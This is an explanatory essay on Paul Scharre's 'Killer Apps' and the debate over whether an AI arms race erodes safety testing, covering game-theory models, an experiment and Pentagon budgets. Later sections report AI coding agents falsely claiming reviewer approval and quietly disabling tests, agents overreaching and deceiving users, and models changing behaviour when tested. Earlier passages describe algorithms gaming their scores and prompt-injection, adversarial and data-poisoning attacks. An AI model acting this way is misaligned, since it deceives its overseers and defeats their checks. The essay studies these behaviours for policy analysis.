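# Paul Scharre's "Killer Apps" and the argument over the AI arms race

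## What did "Killer Apps" argue?

*Killer Apps*, a 2019 Foreign Affairs essay by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, is about competition between states in artificial intelligence (AI). Scharre feared that governments, each believing the others to be racing ahead, would rush unsafe AI systems into use. He called the result a race to the bottom on safety, in which each rival cuts safety work to keep up, leaving all of them less safe. This worried him more than a country falling behind its rivals, which many officials at the time saw as the main danger. His argument depends on two causal claims, that competition between states erodes the testing of AI systems and that talk of an "AI arms race" makes the erosion worse.

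Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. According to his Just Security biography, it was the department's first policy on the subject. When the essay appeared, he directed the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He is now its executive vice president.

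### The setting, 2017 to 2019

The essay opens with Vladimir Putin's remark, in a September 2017 "science lesson" to start the Russian school year, that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Meyer (2017) pointed out in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that Putin also called a monopoly undesirable and promised that Russia would share its know-how, but this qualification got lost. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits the remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics, and Scharre wrote that the view behind it had become commonplace in the world's capitals.

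Two months before Putin spoke, China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a plan to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted China to have a first-mover advantage. It also admitted that China lagged in basic theory and high-end chips, and wrote that AI development had to stay safe and controllable.

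In early 2019 the White House released the American AI Initiative and the Pentagon published an AI strategy. Washington was also worried about opposition at home. Employees at Google and Microsoft had objected to their companies' Pentagon contracts, and Google had dropped a project that used AI to analyse video footage. Scharre noted that China's government does not permit this kind of open dissent, and that its policy of "military-civil fusion" makes it easier to move commercial technology into the armed forces.

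People called all this an arms race, and Scharre used the phrase in its everyday sense, to mean a contest between states over a technology. Security scholars define it more narrowly, and in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he later accepted that military competition in AI does not meet their definition.

A year before the essay, Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, made a related argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report whose launch event Scharre hosted. Danzig observed that the American military seeks technological superiority largely to deter attack, but deterrence only works against deliberate attacks, not accidents. New technologies also spread quickly to other militaries, whose safety standards he expected to be lower and less well funded. He therefore thought that pursuing superiority tends to raise the risk of somebody losing control of what they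 have built. He had little faith in the usual reassurance that a human "in the loop" takes the final decision, and told Breaking Defense that "error is as important as malevolence" in *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018).

Danzig attributed the danger to the complexity of the technologies and their spread. Scharre agreed and added another cause, the belief that a race is under way.

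### What Scharre granted to the other side

Scharre took the stakes of AI leadership seriously. He ranked the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent alongside Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and counted five Chinese firms among the previous year's ten best-funded AI start-ups. He wrote that China's goal for 2030, which would have looked fanciful ten years earlier, was now a real possibility. He expected the leading country to gain both economically and militarily. AI systems can take in more information than people, and faster, which makes them useful for following a chaotic battle and directing swarms of robots, though he thought humans would remain better at higher-level strategy. He also wrote that the United States might keep its lead in AI but still lose its military advantage because of the rift between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley.

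Scharre called it logical for a country to respond to a rival's progress in AI by investing more, but he objected that AI also endangers whoever wins.

Scharre wrote that the real threat would come from humans and that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising". Part of that threat is deliberate misuse, which the essay discusses at length. Its examples include faked videos, automated propaganda, China's use of facial recognition and predictive policing against the Uighurs, and a Chinese company's deal to build a national database of faces for Zimbabwe. Such misuse doesn't depend on a race, because a government can use AI to repress its citizens whether or not it fears a rival, and a well-tested surveillance system serves that purpose better than a faulty one. The argument about racing concerns systems that fail in ways their own governments don't want.

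### How a race would produce an accident

Scharre started from the premise that AI systems were "powerful but unreliable." They performed impressively under the conditions their makers had planned for but could fail abruptly outside them. A government can find many such failures through test and evaluation, the checks made before and after a military system enters operational use to show that it works and fails safely. But testing an AI system often takes even more time and money than testing traditional military hardware, because a more complex system has more ways to go wrong.

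If the first country to field a system gains a large advantage, every month of testing risks letting a rival get there first. A government that thinks its rival is close will be tempted to stop testing early. Scharre wrote that the mere perception that others are rushing ahead could push a government to rush as well, so two governments could hurry each other along without either being near a breakthrough. If one of them then fields a weapon or a cyber tool that malfunctions, the result could be a disaster for everyone involved.

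Scharre illustrated this with a hypothetical case. A government develops an AI system that can break into its adversaries' computer networks without being noticed. The first government to deploy such a tool would gain a huge advantage. The government worries that an adversary is working on something similar, so it cuts its tests short and deploys early. The example suits the argument because states keep hacking tools secret, and neither side can easily check whether its fear is justified. Scharre did not describe the accident that might follow. Danzig's report gives some idea of it, listing AI systems and computer viruses among the things that one country might release by accident and that could then become every country's problem.

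Scharre gave many examples to show that AI systems are unreliable, but he gave less support for the claim his argument depends on, that competition makes a government cut testing. For that, he offered the hypothetical case, which shows how it could happen, and one sentence saying that the same thing had already happened in other industries, such as self-driving cars. That sentence is about companies, and he cited no government that had shortened the tests of an AI system out of fear of a rival.

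### The evidence that AI was unreliable in 2019

Older AI systems follow rules that programmers write in advance, and they cannot handle circumstances the programmers did not foresee. In machine learning, the method behind the boom that began in 2012, the programmer supplies data and the system derives its own rules from them. For example, it learns from thousands of labelled photographs to associate certain patterns with the names of objects. How well the system performs depends on the quality of its data. Scharre cited a 2018 MIT Media Lab study of three leading facial recognition systems, all of which did much worse on dark-skinned faces than on light-skinned ones. Engineers often cannot explain why a machine learning system produced a given answer, which also makes its failures hard to predict.

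Another problem is that a system may meet its goal as written without doing what its designers intended. Scharre took his examples mainly from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms. These programs generate many candidate solutions, score them, and breed new candidates from the best. One experiment scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. The researcher hoped for legs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. In another experiment, an algorithm for repairing faulty software scored each candidate program on how closely its output matched the correct answers in a set of files. One candidate deleted the files, which gave it and all its competitors perfect scores.

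Lehman and colleagues chose the best of 90 submissions, so these stories cannot show how often such things happen. In most cases somebody noticed the odd result, looked into it and corrected the score or the simulation. This supports Scharre's argument, because noticing and correcting take time that he expected a hurried government to give up. The algorithms differ from the deep neural networks that governments were then buying, but the researchers themselves drew a parallel with alignment in other kinds of AI, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its designers intend. Scharre's evidence therefore raises something close to the worry about machines with the wrong goals, even though he dismissed the science-fiction version of it.

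An enemy can also cause failures on purpose. One way is to corrupt the data a system learns from. In 2016 Twitter users fed offensive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, and within a day it was repeating racist and anti-Semitic language. Another is to use an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the system misreads it. Researchers had made a plastic turtle that an object-recognition system identified as a rifle, and put a few small black and white squares on a stop sign so that a neural network read it as a speed-limit sign. Scharre imagined a military version in which a classifier mistakes a satellite image of a hospital for an airfield. Attackers could create adversarial examples without access to the training data or the algorithm, and as of 2019 nobody knew of a complete defence.

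Another of his examples involves ordinary software. When F-22 fighter jets first flew across the International Date Line, their onboard computers failed and almost left the aircraft stranded over the ocean. The jets were on their first foreign deployment, from Hawaii to Japan, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*. The incident shows that even an expensive, heavily tested machine can have a fault that appears only in real use.

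The other example comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO reviewed security tests that the Pentagon had run on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers had used "relatively simple tools and techniques" to take control of systems and had largely gone unnoticed, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. One team had only 41 hours with the system it was testing. Scharre wrote that programme managers dismissed GAO's findings as unrealistic, but GAO reported that they had discounted results from the Pentagon's own testers, which is arguably worse.

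Scharre used the GAO findings to show that governments will come to depend on a powerful technology before it is secure. The findings support that claim, but they give less support to the idea that rivalry is to blame, because the kind of neglect GAO described can happen without a race. GAO traced the weaknesses to modern weapons' reliance on computers, the Pentagon's late start on the problem, and its limited understanding of how to build secure systems.

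### The four recommendations

Scharre first asked for more funding for safety research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, already planned to spend $2 billion over five years on a programme called AI Next, much of it aimed at the limitations of existing systems. He wanted the White House to put more of the American AI Initiative's funding into safety research and to ask Congress for additional money.

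He also wanted agencies to test whether a system will keep working in the real world while an adversary tries to defeat it, not just whether it meets its design specifications. He recommended finding faults with computer simulation, as makers of self-driving cars do, and with red teams, which attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. He said the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies should each have red teams, so that developers could repair a system before it went live.

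Simulated tests can also mislead if the simulator is flawed, as a military example in the collection Scharre drew on shows. In 1997 a researcher used an evolutionary algorithm to design software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The algorithm almost immediately produced solutions that scored as near-perfect. They created a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero, which counted as a very gentle landing. Developers who rely on simulated tests therefore also need time to check the simulator.

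Better testing takes time, and a government that believes it is in a race will be reluctant to spend that time. Scharre's third recommendation was therefore that officials tone down their talk of an arms race. Such talk, he wrote, could easily become self-fulfilling by encouraging adversaries to cut corners on safety. His example was Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's chief official for research and engineering, who had said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. The example is odd, since Griffin was denying that his country had joined a race, but Scharre objected that the remark showed no awareness of the risks. He wanted officials to speak as much about AI's reliability and security as about its value.

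Finally, he urged the United States to work with other countries on AI safety, "even hostile ones". He conceded that cooperation on new technologies had a mixed record but cited successes from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit some nuclear delivery systems that both considered especially destabilising, and Washington had encouraged other nuclear powers to adopt safeguards against unauthorised use. He proposed more international funding for safety research, and talks with China and Russia about which uses of AI carry unacceptable risks of escalation or loss of control. He did not say what an agreement might contain or how anyone would verify it. A year earlier, Danzig's report for CNAS had been somewhat more specific, listing measures from shared reporting of accidents and common contingency plans to norms and treaties.

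## Does competition make AI systems less safe?

Scharre's essay offered little more than a hypothetical case to support its claim that competition makes governments cut testing. Since then, researchers have built mathematical models of such races and run one as an experiment, and Scharre has added some historical examples.

### When rushing pays

Suppose two states are about to field similar AI weapons. Each can test its weapon fully or rush it into service, and neither knows what the other will do. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3. If both rush, each gets 1, because both end up with unreliable weapons. A state that tests while its rival rushes gets 0. The outcome depends on how much a state gains by rushing while its rival tests.

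| A state's choice | Payoff if the rival tests | Payoff if the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 3 | 0 |
| Field early (small head start) | 2 | 1 |
| Field early (large head start) | 4 | 1 |

When the head start is small, a state that is sure whether its rival will test or rush does best by doing the same. If it thinks the rival will rush with probability q, it can expect 3(1 − q) from testing and 2(1 − q) + q from rushing, so testing is better as long as q is below one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Two states that would both prefer to test can still end up rushing if each thinks the other probably will.

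With the large head start, the expected payoff from rushing is 4(1 − q) + q, which is always 1 more than the expected payoff from testing. This makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, because each state rushes no matter what it believes about the other, though both would be better off if both tested.

Scharre's advice to tone down talk of a race can help only in an assurance game, where a government's choice depends on what it believes about its rival. In a prisoner's dilemma, changing perceptions would achieve nothing, and governments would have to change the payoffs, for example with an enforceable agreement.

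In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report for the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon worked out what separates the two games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as war or uncontrolled AI. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of reaching AGI first.

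Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from ½ to 1 − x, a gain worth (½ − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a version of the assurance game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is ¼, the gain is 2, so mutual caution is stable only if both countries estimate the cost, c, at more than 2.

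Scharre's advice about perceptions therefore works best when governments already think the technology is very dangerous. Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, since it would suffer the shared harm either way. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each country to verify the other's actions. Their model is a limited test of Scharre's claim because it assumes that speed raises risk and that both governments see the same dangers and rewards. The report concedes that haste could instead cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows development.

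### What rivals know about each other

Scharre worried about governments that misjudge their rivals' progress. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies this problem with a model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state has some research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A higher safety level lowers the state's performance, and the better performer is more likely to win. The winner then deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states.

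When states learn each other's capabilities, the race can become safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Which effect is larger depends on how much a small lead matters. If luck plays a big part in who wins, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. If a small lead all but guarantees victory, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

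In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the "enmity" between the states, a number from 0 to 1 for how much each minds losing. With an enmity of 0.5, a state with a lead of 0.5 can be completely safe. A state with a lead of only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster if it wins.

So correcting a government's exaggerated fear of its rival usually helps, as Scharre assumed, but telling two close rivals the truth may not. In Scharre's scenario, unlike in the basic model, a losing state can also field a faulty weapon. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's carelessness could contribute to a disaster, the race became more dangerous because each state gained less from its own caution.

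Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing as evidence about testing. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had four missiles to its own 40. The false belief sped up an American weapons programme, but Emery-Xu and colleagues give no evidence that the Americans tested the missiles less as a result.

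The Manhattan Project comes closer. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the government to allow time for more calculations. The team showed that this was unlikely, but some members were still worried when it carried out the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the hurry partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain the final decision to go ahead.

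### Does it matter how many competitors there are?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies rather than states. Each company divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

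If the number of companies is below a critical level, giving them all more resources makes the result safer, because they expect to gain from reaching AGI and can spend more on safety too. Above that level, extra resources make the result more dangerous, and companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. A government could reason the same way.

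An earlier model, from Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), produced a different result on the number of competitors. In it, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The two models therefore differ on whether a race among many is worse than a race between two. In both, a race between two is more dangerous than a single developer working alone, which is the more relevant comparison for the United States and China.

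### An experiment with paired players

Models show what rational players would do under given assumptions. To see what people actually do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2.

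A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both other groups. These rates are high given the stakes. In the 90 percent group, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each over a race of average length, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each.

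The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a person's general taste for gambling would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the rival's last move was the strongest predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same roughly doubled. That fits Scharre's idea of governments hurrying each other along. But in the analysis the researchers had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

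The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. The danger fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas Scharre feared accidents that would also harm other countries. Members of the public playing for a few pounds may not behave as defence ministries do.

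### Cases of skipped tests

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre gave a real example of a military cutting tests short. The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. The April 2000 crash, which killed 19, involved a "vortex ring state", in which a rotor loses lift during a fast descent. The programme had planned 103 tests of this hazard but carried out 33.

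GAO found that schedule pressure had led the programme to skip the rest. The programme manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. In Scharre's account, neither GAO nor the manager mentioned a foreign rival. The case shows that a deadline can lead a military to skip most of its tests for a deadly hazard. A race with another country could create such deadlines, but this case isn't evidence that one ever has.

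Scharre's examples that do involve rivals are commercial. He wrote that competition may have played a role in accidents involving self-driving cars and airliner automation, and he cited press reports about Uber and Boeing's hurry to beat Airbus with the 737 MAX. These cases support the idea that rivalry can make an organisation careless. But a company can lose customers to a competitor within months, while a peacetime military may wait decades to find out whether its weapons are better than a rival's.

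### Reasons to expect the opposite

Militaries have strong reasons to want reliable weapons, since a faulty one endangers the side that uses it. Scharre acknowledged this and noted that militaries often make their equipment more robust than commercial versions, but he argued that they also tolerate many accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, and accidents accounted for nearly a third of all deaths in service.

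He also rejected the idea that slow military bureaucracies can't rush. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Both replies show that militaries can be careless, but not that competition makes them more careless. Scharre did expect the risk to become particularly acute in wartime.

The other objection comes from the AI industry. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argued that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts other models through realistic scenarios and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores how they behave. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more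 capable, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress.

Rinehart's evidence shows that models improved while companies were competing, but not that competition caused the improvement. He acknowledged that xAI, in the same market, was "a different story altogether". He also warned that the trend might not hold for much more capable models.

Competition may well reward some kinds of safety and not others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should make AI companies invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from the quality of the product. It also argues that companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing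 may lose customers to a less cautious one. It says countries may face a similar choice, especially if they think others are not taking comparable precautions.

Rinehart's argument is also harder to apply to weapons. Millions of people use commercial AI models every day and quickly find their faults. Scharre pointed out that militaries are slow to adapt partly because they lack this kind of feedback on how their equipment performs in realistic competition. The same lack of feedback is a reason to doubt that competition will lead militaries to fix a badly tested weapon before a war exposes its faults.

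### Is AI still "powerful but unreliable"?

AI is far more powerful than it was when Scharre wrote that phrase, but it remains unreliable, partly in new ways. Attackers can still make it fail. In March 2026 the security company Gray Swan reported on a contest in which 464 red teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model proved vulnerable to the technique they used, indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task.

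Some newer failures look less like mistakes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study of 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents, found severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2 percent of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it. The research organisation METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. The list does not measure how common such behaviour is, but it shows that it also happens outside laboratory tests.

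A 2 percent rate may be acceptable in an office where people check the results, but it would be alarming in a system that chooses targets or attacks computer networks. Testing has also become harder in a way that Scharre didn't foresee. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A government now needs more time to establish that a system is safe, so it has more to gain by skipping the work. However, none of this evidence is about military systems or shows that competition caused the faults.

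### From accidents to loss of control

Rendall and colleagues apply Scharre's reasoning to the kind of danger he had dismissed as a robot uprising. They write that a race exposes a country to three risks: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of AI altogether. The last risk concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If such a system had goals its makers did not intend, it might, even without hating anyone, resist correction and use resources that people need.

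Rendall and colleagues link racing to danger in the same way as Scharre. They argue that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so the least careful developer may get there first. A race leaves less time for work on alignment and draws money and researchers away from it. It also encourages secrecy and hinders cooperation between rivals on safety research. The outcomes differ, because a government can withdraw a faulty weapon after an accident but might not be able to switch off a superintelligent system that had copied itself elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues accept that nobody knows how likely this is.

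Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a large lead so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues partly supports this, since a state with a large lead can choose a high level of safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes both that China would not attack before the United States succeeded and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about safety.

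If governments took the risk of losing control seriously, that would raise the shared cost in RAND's model and could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which both sides could safely hold back. But Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Governments that think this way will underestimate that cost and see a reason to race even when holding back would serve them better.

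## Is "arms race" the wrong description, and does using it do harm?

Scharre feared that governments that kept hearing about an AI arms race would start to act as if they were in one. By 2021 he also thought the phrase was inaccurate. The two claims are separate, since the phrase could do damage by making governments hurry whether or not it is accurate.

### Why Scharre rejected the label

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre first objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and not a weapon. He expected most of its long-term benefits to come from civilian uses. Productivity gains compound and eventually help pay for military power. Between 1830 and 1890, for example, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person by industrialising early, while Russia's grew by 7 percent. Countries can therefore race to adopt AI without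 building up arms. Heather Roff had made a similar case in April 2019, around the time "Killer Apps" came out, writing that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries".

His other objection was about spending. In 1979 Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry rather than domestic pressures. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, which can reach 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for unusually rapid growth.

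Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met every part of this definition except the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Wallace's test is about growth rather than share, but even fast growth in an item this small could hardly affect the total. For AI alone to raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 percent, spending on it would have had to rise by $35 billion in one year, to eight times its size.

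The spending test is a poor measure of the danger described in "Killer Apps", because a government can rush a faulty program into service for a tiny fraction of its defence budget. Scharre therefore kept his warning about skipped tests and replaced the label with "security dilemma". The political scientist Robert Jervis used this term for situations in which a state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. Charles Glaser pointed out that this isn't always bad for the state, since a less secure rival may be easier to deter. But the rival may also react in ways that leave both worse off. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained a significant military advantage.

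Scharre thought something similar could happen with the speed of war. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its rivals let machines decide and the machines were faster, "even if they're bad". If one side automates to act first, the other has to follow, and eventually battles may move too fast for political leaders to limit or stop. Automated trading has already caused sudden crashes in financial markets, but regulators can pause trading, while nobody has the power to make states pause a war.

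Katja Grace objects to the label for a different reason, one that doesn't depend on how much governments spend. In a race, going faster helps whoever does it. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that with AI this isn't clear, even for a purely selfish competitor.

### Would the spending test give the same answer today?

Pentagon spending plans have changed a great deal since 2021. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, would raise the total by about 42 percent. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives that total as $1,450 billion, including $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". Of that $102.5 billion, $53.6 billion is for drones and defences against them, $46 billion is for AI infrastructure, and most of the rest is for a partly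 classified programme called AI-enabled deterrence.

The $102.5 billion is about 7 percent of the request, ten times the share that Scharre cited. The comparison is rough, because his figure covered only AI research and development, while the drone money includes $14.4 billion for counter-drone systems and $13.5 billion for logistics. Without the drone money, the share is a little over 3 percent.

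Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the budget of the office that tests and evaluates drones for the Pentagon would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year under the request. Some of the increase may be bookkeeping, since a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all unmanned programmes together for the first time.

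If Congress approved the whole request, Scharre's argument from spending would no longer work. The total would grow at several times Wallace's threshold, and the money for technology and autonomy alone would equal about 10 percent of the current budget. But all of that money is in a one-time package of $350 billion that needs a separate bill. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a bill of that size is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, expected a final total closer to $1 trillion, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026).

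The Senate's draft totals $1,073 billion. The request implies a current budget of about $1,020 billion, so the draft would mean growth of roughly 5 percent before inflation, while Coons's figure would mean a slight fall. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* highlights only $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the bill the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history after inflation, but puts it at 3.22 percent of the economy, well below the Cold War average.

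American spending still falls well short of Wallace's threshold on the budget that Congress seems likely to pass. Passing it would not be enough to make an arms race, because the test also requires abnormal growth in a rival's spending. Scharre still rejects the label. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said AI was roughly 1 percent of the defence budget and described an "adoption competition" over which military can put the technology to use.

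Spending on autonomy could also grow very fast within a flat total budget, and Wallace's test would not detect it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that if the extra money didn't come, the department would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

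### How talk of a race could do harm

In the two-state game with a small head start, talk of a race could convince each government that its rival will rush, which makes rushing look safer. Showing that this happens in practice would require evidence that leaders adopt the framing, that they cut testing because of it, and that rivals respond by cutting theirs.

Exaggerated fear has distorted military planning before. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, by Haydn Belfield and a co-author in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, uses the history of nuclear competition to warn against suboptimal arming, Glaser's term for a build-up "poorly matched" to a state's security environment. Such a build-up wastes money and may alarm a rival, even if the state skips no tests.

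Evidence that leaders have adopted the framing is easy to find. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of American politicians and AI companies using the race with China as an argument against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained that state AI laws could undermine national security.

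Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows companies down considerably, and a country that races without safeguards ends up safer. He disputes all three claims. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. A government that gives up safety rules to gain a lead may therefore still face the risks long after the lead is gone.

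His evidence shows that people use the race as an argument, but it's harder to tell how often the argument changes a decision. AI companies would have commercial reasons to oppose regulation even without competition from China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that America would lose the race without it, but it did not become law. These disputes are also about rules for companies, not how militaries test weapons.

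Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, similarly argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China to justify looser safety standards for military AI than other military technology has to meet. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who developed methods during the Cold War for analysing the risks of nuclear technology. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

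This history also weakens the claim that talk of an arms race is bound to erode safety. Scharre cites the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union as a real arms race, yet American engineers set demanding safety standards during it. Starr's limit applied to power stations, not bombs, but it suggests that officials can believe they are in a race and still insist on testing.

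### The Pentagon memo of January 2026

The US Department of War (2026) drew the opposite conclusion in its AI strategy, which its secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued as a memo on 9 January 2026. He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He also used the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre had advised governments to avoid, and argued that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

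In the memo, Hegseth turned this view into orders. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting, hiring and security approvals, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons that Scharre helped to draft, is not a law, so the board could in principle waive parts of it.

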